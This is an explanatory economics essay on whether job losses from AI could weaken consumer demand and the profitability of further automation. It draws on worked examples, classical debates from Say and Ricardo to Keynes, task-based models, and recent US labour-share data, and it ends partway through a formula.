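# Technological unemployment from AI, consumer demand and the return on further automation

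## How could lost jobs reduce the return on further automation?

Technological unemployment, the loss of paid work to machines or software, could reduce the return on further automation because workers are also customers. If enough of them lose their pay, firms will sell less, and a further round of automation may then earn less than the previous one did. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about how much technological unemployment there is and how long it lasts. AI has reopened the argument because it can do office work that earlier machines didn't do, though most of the debate is about the people who lose their jobs, not the effect on firms.

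The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes a blunt version from the writer Martin Ford, who held that a mass-market economy must decline once automation has gone far enough, since the people who live on wages are the people who buy the products. Put more carefully, the argument is a chain of four claims:

1. AI takes wage income away from workers.
2. Spending falls, because workers spend more of their income than owners do.
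3. No other spending fills the gap.
4. Firms therefore earn less from new automation.

The conclusion requires all four. Any one can fail while the other three hold, and critics have challenged different ones.

### From tasks to wages

Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as answering a customer's query, that a person can do, or that capital can do once the technology exists. Capital here means machines, buildings and software, including AI. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest.

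In some models, capital's share of income equals its share of tasks. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) assume that firms spend equally on every task, so if capital does 40% of the tasks, its owners receive 40% of the income. Automating another tenth of all tasks then moves another tenth of national income from workers to capital owners.

Estimates of labor's share vary with how it is measured. The official US measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, is the compensation workers receive divided by the value of the sector's output at current prices. For the second quarter of 2026, the Tax Foundation, a think tank, compared the agency's figure of 53% with a measure from the national accounts, in which workers received 50.4% of gross domestic income, the total that everyone earns from producing the country's output. The national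 accounts measure had fallen to 49.6% by the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If output grows from 100 to 130 while labour's share drops from 60% to 50%, their total pay rises from 60 to 65. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a declining labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They prove that, for any given amount of capital per worker, there is a labour share that maximises wages, and that more automation raises pay when the actual share is above that level. If they are right about today's economies, the first claim fails and the later claims lose their premise. Their proof is for a competitive economy, though, and it concerns what workers earn from output that firms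 can sell. The second and third claims deal with whether anyone buys the extra 30.

### A worked example

The marginal propensity to consume is the share of extra income that a household spends. Aggregate demand is total spending in an economy, made up of consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports.

Suppose an economy has an income of 100 a year. Workers receive 60 in wages and spend all of it. Owners receive 40 in profits and spend half, which is 20. Firms spend another 20 on investment, meaning new buildings, equipment and software. Total spending is 60 + 20 + 20 = 100, just enough to buy everything the economy produces. If firms then automate some tasks and this moves 10 from wages to profits, workers spend 50, owners spend 25 and firms still invest 20, so total spending falls to 95.

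The missing 5 equals the income that moved from workers to owners multiplied by the difference between the two groups' propensities to consume, or 10 × (1 − 0.5). If owners spent all their income, as workers do, the shift would perhaps have been unfair, but it would not have reduced sales. Instead, owners save the 5, which brings their saving to 25 a year, while firms want to invest only 20.

Spending does not stay at 95, because firms that sell 95 cannot go on paying out 100. According to the Bank of Canada (2021), when demand for a business's product drops, the business cuts prices or raises them more slowly, buys fewer materials, and lays off staff or reduces their hours. The lost income then reduces spending at other businesses. If wages stay at half of income, investment stays at 20 and prices do not move, spending drops from 95 to about 91 in the next round and eventually settles at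 80.

| | Before | Just after the shift | Once the rounds have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Workers' spending | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Owners' spending | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Investment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total spending | 100 | 95 | 80 |

In the table, profits rise to 50 when firms cut the wage bill, then fall back to 40. Only owners save in this economy, and they save half their profits. Their saving must end up equal to the 20 that firms invest, so profits must return to 40 whatever happens to wages. Owners as a group gain nothing from the automation, and workers lose 20. If weak sales also led firms to invest less, as in one of Fornaro and Wolf's scenarios, profits would end up below 40.

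Imas works through a harsher case in which labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Prices drop by 30%, but households buy only slightly more in response. Output falls by nearly 48%. Imas still answers the question in his title with "Probably not", because he thinks the assumptions are too extreme to hold together in practice. One of them, that owners' extra saving does not turn into extra investment, also accounts for most of the losses in the table.

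### What could supply the missing 5

Investment is the obvious candidate, and AI needs a lot of it. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) put AI investment at $650 billion in February 2026, about 2% of US gross domestic product. In the example, that would be 2 of the missing 5, if firms would not otherwise have invested the money. The investment also has to continue every year, and *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, describes the surge as increasingly debt-financed.

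Owners could also spend more. If they spent 60% of their profits instead of half, they would spend 30 of their 50 in profits and the gap would close. Workers could borrow the 5 that owners have left over, which would close the gap until the lenders wanted the money back. The government could also borrow the 5 and spend it. If it instead taxed owners and paid the money to workers, it would have to transfer the full 10, because owners would have spent half of that money themselves. Finally, foreigners could buy more of the country's exports, though this can't work for all countries at once.

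In *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028, the investment research firm Citrini Research imagined AI layoffs leading to 10.2% unemployment. The memo describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Some critics think accounting rules this out. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If labour's share fell from 56% to 46%, owners would receive the difference, consume some of it and save the rest, and their savings would finance investment. Citadel Securities adds that if measured output rises, some kind of spending must rise with it.

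Accounting rules out Ghost GDP, in which output rises while every kind of spending falls. But it allows the slump in the table, where output falls from 100 to 80 and income equals spending at both levels. Whether such a slump happens depends on the last step in Albrecht's reply, that savings finance investment, which is a claim about behaviour. That claim often holds, partly because a central bank can cut interest rates until firms want to invest more. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the central bank's ability to do this separates an AI boom from an AI slump.

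Citadel Securities also lists what it would take for AI to cause a lasting fall in demand: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment, and an unlimited supply of computing power. Some shortfall seems possible under less extreme conditions, since moving a sixth of wages was enough to cause one in the example. The list is more persuasive as a set of requirements for a shortfall large enough to outweigh the extra output that AI makes possible.

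### One industry and the whole economy

Much of the disagreement comes from applying conclusions about one industry to all of them. Imas illustrates the risk of doing this with a parable he credits to the economist Tom Cunningham. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, and everyone lives on fish and coconuts. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishing crews switch to picking coconuts. They still earn wages, fish is now cheap, and they may well be better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, or 200 units in total, while the machines could produce 10,000.

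The first invention eliminated the jobs in fishing, and the second eliminated those in coconut picking. A study of either industry alone would have found similar losses. But only the second invention left the island short of customers, and only because the owners had eaten all they wanted and didn't want anything else.

The Citrini memo runs into the same difficulty. It describes companies that cut 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their licences with ServiceNow, which sells workplace software by the user. ServiceNow loses revenue but, as Albrecht points out, its customers save money that they can use for something else. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith similarly separates the claim that AI will disrupt particular industries from the claim that the disruption will crash the economy. The first claim could be entirely right even if the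 second is wrong.

### Less money or fewer goods

If spending falls from 100 to 95, people may still buy just as many goods, because automation lowers costs and competition tends to make firms pass some of the saving on to customers. If prices fall by 5%, 95 buys what 100 bought before. If they fall by 10%, it buys about 5.6% more. Albrecht argues that prices naturally limit any downward spiral, since greater supply lowers prices and people then buy more.

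This has limits. People eventually stop buying more of a product as it gets cheaper. Imas's example is artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not want 40,000 times as much of it. Debts also don't shrink when prices fall, so households and firms have a harder time repaying them from smaller money incomes.

The quantity of goods also matters because it can be compared with potential output, which is what an economy would produce if everyone who wants work had a job. Jahan and Mahmud explain in *The Output Gap* that economists use this comparison to see how far an economy is from what it can produce. On the island, the second invention raised potential output enormously while actual output fell. In a milder case, sales could grow every year but more slowly than the capacity to produce. Firms would then have idle machines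 while their revenue rose, and it would be hard to say that lost wages had made automation a bad investment.

### A brake or a spiral

Suppose the first three claims hold and sales really are weak. Two opposite conclusions are still available.

One possibility is that lost jobs weaken consumer demand, which makes further automation less profitable. Suppose an automated ordering system costs a firm 90 a year, regardless of use, and saves 1 on every order. The firm gains 10 a year if it gets 100 orders, but if demand falls to 80 orders, the system would lose 10, so the firm keeps its staff instead. Weak demand also reduces the return on automation meant to increase output, because firms have no reason to add capacity without customers for the extra output.

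Alternatively, weak demand could set off a spiral. A firm with falling sales needs to save money, and it can do so by replacing staff with AI if AI is cheaper. The Citrini memo gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total bill has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Poor sales don't make that switch less worthwhile. The memo describes a cycle with "no natural brake", in which layoffs reduce spending, lower spending squeezes profits, and squeezed firms automate again.

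The fourth claim therefore depends partly on the kind of automation. When orders fall, a firm becomes cautious about automation with a large fixed cost, but not about a service it can rent by the month in place of a salary. The claim also depends on whose return is meant. In the table, owners as a group gained nothing, but a single firm that had refused to automate would have kept paying the old wages and still lost sales because of other firms' layoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this difference by assuming that each firm keeps its whole cost saving but bears only part of the lost sales. The return to all firms together can therefore fall to zero while each firm still has good reason to automate.

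Other forces could slow automation even if consumer demand stayed strong. Citadel Securities argues that a rush to automate would raise the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. Displaced workers may also accept lower pay, which could make them cheaper than automation for some tasks. Both are plausible, but neither is evidence for the four-link argument, which depends on weak demand.

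Lost jobs could slow automation temporarily or limit it permanently. In a temporary slump, output stays below potential for some years, and firms postpone their projects until spending recovers, by which time the technology will have improved. A permanent limit would mean that automation stopped at some share of tasks even after prices, wages, interest rates and government policy had all had time to adjust, and this requires the third claim to hold indefinitely. In an ordinary recession, according to Citrini's memo, overbuilding leads to a slowdown, then to lower interest rates and then to new building. The memo argues that AI layoffs would not correct themselves in this way because AI keeps getting better. This is a reason to expect the layoffs to continue, but not enough to expect that owners, governments and investors would leave the same money unspent year after year.

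## How did earlier economists argue about machines and lost spending?

Economists were already arguing in the early nineteenth century about whether income can go unspent year after year. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that it cannot in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803. People pay for goods with what they earned by producing other goods, so "it is production which opens a demand for products". Someone who finishes a product wants to sell it before it loses value, and then wants to get rid of the money, which can lose value too. Say thought the only way to do that is to buy something. Each new product therefore creates a market for other products equal to its own value, which economists call Say's law. Albrecht used a recent version of it in reply to the Citrini memo, arguing that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone.

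Say knew that merchants often had goods they couldn't sell, but he blamed the wrong mix of production. Either the makers of the unsold good had produced too much, or the makers of other goods had produced too little to buy it. He argued that while one trade loses money, another makes unusually high profits, which attract capital and workers until the glut clears, unless a government or a disaster prevents this.

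Say's law does not depend on who receives the income. Even if it is true, it rules out only a fall in firms' total sales, so wages could still fall a long way.

### Sismondi and Malthus

The Swiss economist Sismondi thought that how income was divided affected sales. In a passage that the Marxist writer Rosa Luxemburg quotes, he wrote that in England he saw "production increasing, whilst enjoyments were diminishing". In another passage, which Lenin quotes, he reasoned that wages are a large part of a nation's revenue, so a country that cuts its demand for labour makes itself poorer. Any gain from a new method of production would then nearly always depend on sales abroad.

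Sismondi did not blame the machines. In a passage from Hobson's *Functional socialism*, he imagines a worker who works for himself and whose machine does twelve hours' work in two. The worker would stop after two hours unless he wanted more goods, so his output would never exceed his wants, whereas an employer who sells to strangers has no such limit.

Say answered Sismondi in a footnote. He wrote that English goods were piling up in Brazil because Brazil produced too little to pay for them, and because monopolies and import duties obstructed trade. This may explain the unsold goods in Brazil, but it doesn't address English workers, who produced a great deal and received little of it. Say's argument would cover their case only if English owners spent whatever the workers lost.

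Thomas Malthus argued in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1820) that owners could save too much. Their savings would fund more production while reducing consumption, so output would exceed demand. He thought landlords and their servants were useful because they consumed without adding to output. Jean-Baptiste Say replied in his *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*. He had already rejected the point about servants in his *Treatise*, arguing that people who live on what others produce add no demand because they only spend what the producers would have spent.

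Malthus's argument has a gap, because spending need not fall when owners use their savings to buy equipment and hire builders. He could show that the new capacity might later earn its owners less than they expected, but not that saving itself had reduced demand.

### Ricardo's machine

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the period, agreed with Say about gluts and at first thought that machines benefited every class. If stocking makers could produce four times as many stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some workers would lose their jobs, but their employers' capital would then be used to hire people to make something else. He withdrew this opinion in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that he was probably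 reacting to the automation of textiles, where weavers' real wages did not rise for decades.

Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000 who runs a farm and makes other necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities, which he pays to his workers as wages. They produce £15,000 worth of necessities in a year. He consumes £2,000 of this, a 10% profit on his capital, and starts the next year with £13,000 worth again.

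One year he has half the workers build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, and at the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for the next year's wages.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund for wages at the start | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
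| Machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Fund for the next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The fund for employing labour has shrunk by 58%, so at the old wage more than half the workers lose their jobs. The capitalist's profit is unchanged, so Ricardo asks why the capitalist should care whether his total output is worth £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000.

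Everyone in this example can still sell what they produce, because workers can buy £7,500 less and the farm also produces £7,500 less. Ricardo applies the same point to a clothier who installs a machine and makes less cloth. Farmers used to sell the clothier food, which he passed on to his workers. With fewer workers, he no longer needs that food, so the farmers use their capital to make cloth for themselves or lend it to someone who will.

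Ricardo's example is a problem for the argument that lost wages reduce the return on automation. In the earlier example, firms could still produce 100 but sold only 95. Ricardo's capitalist builds a machine with resources that would otherwise have produced goods for workers, so the drop in those goods offsets the drop in workers' spending. Likewise, if an economy shifted production towards what owners wanted, many people could be out of work without automation becoming less profitable.

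Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery because he feared that doing so would drive capital abroad. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear. He thought that most machines come into use gradually and are bought with new savings, and that cheaper goods would let owners save more and eventually hire more people. He also noted that employers often cannot use a machine profitably until wages rise.

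### Would lower wages bring the jobs back?

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that Ricardo had ended his analysis too early. Wicksell argued that dismissed workers compete for jobs, which lowers wages and makes the old methods that use a lot of labour more profitable again.

In Wicksell's example, ten estates each employ 100 workers at 500 shillings a year. Each estate produces 100,000 shillings' worth of goods, half of which goes to the owner. One owner then finds a method that needs only 50 workers and yields 77,500. Output on that estate falls, but its profit rises to 52,500. As the other 50 workers look for jobs, wages drop to 450. At that wage, the nine other estates each hire five more workers, and the first estate rehires five. Each group of five adds 2,400 shillings to output.

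Everyone now has a job, and total output has risen slightly, from 1,000,000 to 1,001,500. Every owner earns 55,150 with either method, so no one else has a reason to switch methods. But the workers' total pay has fallen from 500,000 to 450,000. The first claim in the chain, that machines take wage income away from workers, can therefore be true even with no unemployment. For this reason, Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, qualifies Wicksell's optimistic conclusion by saying that innovation benefits everyone if it comes with some form of profit-sharing.

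Paul Samuelson sided with Ricardo. His *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) formally proved that a profitable invention can reduce total output, and he followed it in 1989 with *Ricardo Was Right!* The disagreement is about whether wages can stay at their new, lower level. Ricardo assumed that the number of workers adjusts until wages return to subsistence. If subsistence in Wicksell's example is 500 shillings, some workers cannot survive on 450, and their numbers shrink. All ten owners can then adopt the new method with 50 workers each. Output falls to 775,000, while the owners' income rises from 500,000 to 525,000.

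Few people would now expect a population to shrink this way, but a legal minimum wage of 500 would have much the same effect on output and would leave half the workers unemployed. Wicksell saw this, and preferred to let wages fall and supplement workers' incomes from other sources.

### The compensation mechanisms

Lower wages are one of several ways an economy might create work for people whom machines displace. Marx called the general idea the theory of compensation and attacked it in a section of *Capital* titled "The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery". Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2025), in *New Technologies and Employment*, still use the same mechanisms as a benchmark for AI and set out the conditions each one needs.

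**Making the machines.** Somebody has to build the new equipment. Marx imagines a carpet manufacturer who replaces 50 of his 100 workers, each paid £30 a year, with machinery costing £1,500. That equals the wages he no longer pays, but it can't all become wages for mechanics, because it also has to cover the machine maker's materials and profit. The machinery then lasts for years, so the mechanics keep their jobs only if one manufacturer after another mechanises. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz add that firms often buy new machines to replace old ones, which may create no extra work, and that machine makers automate too. (The Russian economist Tugan-Baranovsky later imagined an economy in which machines mostly made more machines.)

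The price cuts that Albrecht relies on restore the lost jobs only if firms compete and people buy enough extra goods. Marx accepted that this could happen to some extent. If power looms produce 400,000 yards of cloth where hand weavers produced 100,000, other workers have to supply four times as much raw material. But he objected that this expanded other industries without guaranteeing work for the original weavers, and that machines would reach those industries too.

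A firm that does not cut its prices makes extra profit, which it can invest in new production. This makes up for the lost jobs only if the investment comes promptly and employs people. In Marx's carpet factory, if the machinery costs only £1,000, the owner has £500 left over, enough to rehire at most about 16 of the 50 workers, and fewer once he has bought materials for them. Delay matters because firms keep introducing new machines. If these displace 1% of workers every year and each worker takes two years to find another job, about 2% are out of work at any time, even though everyone eventually finds one.

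**Lower wages.** Wicksell's mechanism works only if employers can use more people in place of machines and the wage cuts do not reduce sales, as they may when every employer makes them. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz point out that firms which expect weaker sales may decide not to hire, however cheap labour has become.

**New products** are the mechanism that Marx resisted least. This mechanism works best when the new goods take a lot of labour to make and do not simply replace old ones, as smartphones replaced many cameras and music players. Marx thought the new industries employed few people. In the 1861 census of England and Wales, he found 94,145 people working in gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways, out of a working population that he put at about eight million. He also found 1,208,648 servants, slightly more than the number of workers in all the textile factories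 and mines together. Ricardo had expected something similar, since he thought that an owner who spends his income on servants employs more people than one who spends it on furniture.

Economists now usually group these mechanisms under other names, mostly following Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when capital takes over tasks from workers. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks when automation cuts costs and output grows. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear for people to do. They treat reinvestment separately, as capital accumulation. How large each effect will be is an empirical question.

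Marx also considered the spending lost when the 50 carpet workers are dismissed. They used to spend £1,500 a year on food and other necessities, and now they turn from "buyers into non-buyers". Unless demand increases elsewhere, the prices of those necessities fall, and the people who produce them lose wages or jobs in turn. This argument is very close to the second and third claims in the chain, including the condition that no other spending replaces what was lost.

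In the year of the change, though, other spending fills the gap. The manufacturer pays the £1,500 to a machine maker, who pays it on to suppliers and mechanics, and they also have to buy food. The gap can open only later, when the manufacturer no longer needs to buy a machine, and Marx does not say what the manufacturer would then do with the money he saves.

### Keynes in 1930 and 1936

John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He used it for unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years.

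Keynes also thought that demand for many goods might eventually run out. Ricardo had agreed with Adam Smith that the stomach limits the desire for food but nothing limits the desire for conveniences and ornaments. Keynes accepted that some needs, such as the wish to feel superior to other people, may be insatiable, but he thought people could satisfy the rest and then prefer free time to more goods. He imagined a fifteen-hour week that shared out the remaining work. Weak demand of this kind would be welcome, but it assumes that almost everyone is rich, unlike on Imas's island, where the owners had all the fish they wanted and the workers had none.

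Near the start of the essay, Keynes anticipated his later theory by blaming the trouble in 1930 partly on a banking system that had kept interest rates from falling as fast as they needed to. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he explained that saving need not become investment because different people make the two decisions. A household that saves 5 does not place an order for something it will want in ten years. Firms see only that they have sold 5 less, which gives them little reason to invest.

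Earlier economists expected the interest rate to fall until firms borrowed the extra savings. Keynes answered that the rate depends heavily on how much of their wealth people want to keep as money. Say had assumed that anyone with money would be anxious to get rid of it, but Keynes argued that people want to keep more when they are nervous about the future, and the rate can then stay too high for investment to catch up. Total income falls until people can no longer afford the extra saving, as it did in the earlier example when spending went from 100 to 80. Unlike Malthus, Keynes didn't need the savings to be invested for sales to suffer.

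Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, stresses that unemployment from slumps is different from unemployment caused by technology. Keynes's 1936 book gave governments tools against slumps, while his 1930 essay was about labour-saving inventions that come faster than new work. The argument about AI and lost customers involves both kinds. It starts with workers displaced by technology, but firms' profits suffer only if a slump follows. If a government prevented the slump, it could still have many displaced workers to support, and firms would have one less reason to stop automating.

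### The lump of labour fallacy

Critics often say that predictions of technological unemployment rest on the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes over is lost for good. Each of the compensation mechanisms is a reason this belief is wrong. Anyone who predicts the unemployment rate by adding up the tasks that AI can do is making the same mistake.

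Ricardo and Keynes do not assume that the amount of work is fixed. In Ricardo's example, the fund for wages falls from £13,000 to £5,500 in two years. For Keynes, employment depends on spending and can fall as well as rise. To answer either argument, a critic has to show why work would expand enough in the case it describes, and how soon. Wicksell's example does not assume a fixed amount of work either, since all the workers find jobs, but they still end up a tenth poorer.

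The economist Fabio D'Orlando argues that the earlier theories are irrelevant once robots can replace people in every task at lower cost, because those theories assumed machines that needed people alongside them. He is right that new products and cheaper goods would then create work mainly for robots, but he goes too far in dismissing the older theories altogether. Samuelson used a robot example to defend Ricardo, and Wicksell's reasoning still implies that employers would hire people at some wage, though perhaps one that nobody could live on. Wicksell accepted that possibility. He thought an economy could produce plenty for everyone while an extra worker added almost nothing to output, and that people would then have to get most of their income from rent and interest.

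## How much of workers' income could AI displace?

Wicksell's landowners chose between two ways of farming by comparing their costs. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model, firms make that comparison for every task. Suppose a support worker earns $30 an hour and answers 10 queries in that time, while an AI system costs $8 an hour and answers 4. The worker is faster, but her answers cost $3 each and the AI's cost $2, so the firm uses the AI. If her wage fell below $20 an hour, the firm would switch back to her, so AI doesn't take over every task it can do.

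### From tasks to total wages

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) set out the simplest version of the model, which they credit to the economist Joseph Zeira. As in Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they still do, because firms spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each task, however cheap it becomes. If people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks, workers receive 60% of all income.

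Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose AI takes over six of the 60 tasks that people do, and the labour share falls from 60% to 54%. This drop is the displacement effect, and on its own it would cut total wages by 10%. The productivity effect offsets some or all of that cut by raising output. The reinstatement effect raises the labour share again if people get new tasks, such as checking the AI's answers. Without new tasks, output has to grow by about 11% to return total wages to their old level.

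How much output grows depends on how much cheaper the AI is. The table assumes that the number of workers and the amount of capital stay the same and that new tasks don't change output.

| | Before | AI costs 25% less than people | AI costs 90% less | AI costs 90% less, and people get three new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people do, out of 100 | 60 | 54 | 54 | 57 |
| Output | 100 | 101 | 114 | 114 |
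| Labour share | 60% | 54% | 54% | 57% |
| Total wages | 60 | 55 | 62 | 65 |

In the 25% case, workers lose a twelfth of their income and output barely moves. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, where the technology is good enough to replace people but not to make the economy much richer. Self-checkout machines are a common example. When AI costs 90% less, people lose the same six tasks but total wages rise. The break-even saving in this example is about 85%, so AI that is only somewhat cheaper than people is worse for wages than AI that is far cheaper.

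Most automation may be so-so at first, replacing workers with little gain in productivity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that if machines improve gradually, firms switch when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch initially saves nothing. The gains come later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti are also less hopeful about new tasks, because adding one can reduce output if every task is essential.

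Wages also depend on how much capital investors will supply. If they supplied as much as firms wanted without a higher return, even the 25% saving would eventually raise total wages to about 62, but the economy would need roughly a third more capital. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) think it more natural to assume that investors supply more capital only for a higher return. Owners then get some of the gain from automation as a higher return on their wealth, firms invest less than they otherwise would, and wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run.

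### What has happened to the labour share

The US labour share stayed near 63% for much of the period since the Second World War. It began a sustained fall in the early 2000s, according to *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. S&P Global (2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s, 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020.

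The labor share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was about 0.9 percentage points, or 1.6%, lower than a year earlier. The agency first published 52.8% for the second quarter but has since revised its data, so the share did not rise between the two quarters. The series leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, on the broader national accounts measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

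Over that year, hourly compensation still rose 1.0% after inflation and hours worked rose slightly, while output per hour rose 2.1%. So far, the US resembles the case in the table where the labour share falls and total wages rise.

The decline is not limited to the United States, though figures for other rich countries are harder to compare. In an abstract quoted in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026), the economist Loukas Karabarbounis documents a continuing fall in the United States, in other countries and in various industries.

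Economists disagree about why the US labour share has fallen since 1980. Automation is one possible cause. When Moll and colleagues assume that the automation of routine jobs caused the whole fall, their model also produces falling real wages in the lower and middle parts of the distribution and about 75% of the rise in inequality at the top. But the model can't be used to estimate how much of the fall automation caused, because they assume it caused all of it.

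Market power would have a similar effect on the statistics. If a firm with a wage bill of 60 raises its prices so that its sales go from 100 to 110, its labour share drops from 60% to about 55%, even though no task has moved from workers to machines. The New York Fed economists find that the fall in labour's share since the pandemic happened entirely within industries, rather than through a shift towards industries that use little labour. That pattern fits automation and higher mark-ups equally well. They also find that the fall resembles those in earlier business cycles, which is some evidence against a new cause such as AI.

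Part of the decline in labor's share of income comes from earnings being reclassified as profit. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, in the economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter econjared, describes work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, consultants and other owners who work in their own businesses. Changes in tax law made it cheaper for these owners to take their earnings as profit, and Zidar and Zwick conclude that this explains about a third of the decline. This third hardly matters for the argument about lost customers, because a doctor who takes profit instead of a salary has no less to spend.

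AI has probably contributed little to the fall in the labour share so far. The chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon told Fortune (2026) that the productivity behind the share's record low came from older automation, cost control and capital spending. Haver Analytics, a data firm, writes that an AI-driven fall "hasn't happened yet". Most of the ten-point fall came before employers could have replaced office workers with language models.

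### Estimates based on exposed tasks

The usual way to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) over the next decade is to multiply the share of tasks that AI takes on by the cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut the cost of 5% of the economy's tasks by 15%, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.75%.

Acemoglu (2024) used this method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* and estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method but questioned some of his data, and got 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have made the economy less than 1% richer under the first estimate and about 7% richer under the second.

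*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also follows Acemoglu's method. The group counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and estimates that 40% of labour income is potentially exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. It still expects AI to raise output by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

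Workers would not necessarily lose all the income that is exposed to AI. In the simplest task model, if AI took over everything that Penn Wharton counts as exposed, a labour share of 53% would fall to about 32%, or to about 42% with Acemoglu's figure. Penn Wharton and Acemoglu both forecast much milder effects because they assume that firms will find it worthwhile to automate only part of the exposed work.

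Workers can lose substantial income to AI even if it raises productivity only a little. A productivity estimate can be low because AI takes over few tasks, in which case workers lose little, or because AI saves little on each task it takes over, which is called so-so automation. Acemoglu, whose own estimate is low, predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income.

These estimates also use judgements about AI from 2024 or earlier. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the share of office work that AI could do is probably higher than in either estimate. The assumptions about cost savings and the speed of adoption may be less outdated, because firms can take years to reorganise around a tool that already works.

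### Weak links

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, and when. By this count, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In the simplest model, labour's share of income should then have fallen to 19%, but capital's share rose only from 35% to 42%. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and some of their results depend heavily on it, but the count would have to be very wrong for the simplest model to fit the data.

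In that model, firms keep spending the same fraction of their budget on a task as it becomes cheaper, which is unrealistic. If paperwork became nearly free, a hospital would spend the savings on nurses rather than on more paperwork. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily production shifts towards whatever has become cheaper. When the elasticity is below 1, tasks that become cheaper take a shrinking share of the budget, and the tasks that remain slow and expensive, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit the whole economy's output.

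Automation lowers the labour share by moving tasks from workers to capital, but it also raises the share by making the automated tasks so cheap that more income goes to the tasks people still do. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated every year. Almost all tasks are eventually automated, but workers still receive about two thirds of income.

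Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some set of tasks. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy's costs and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

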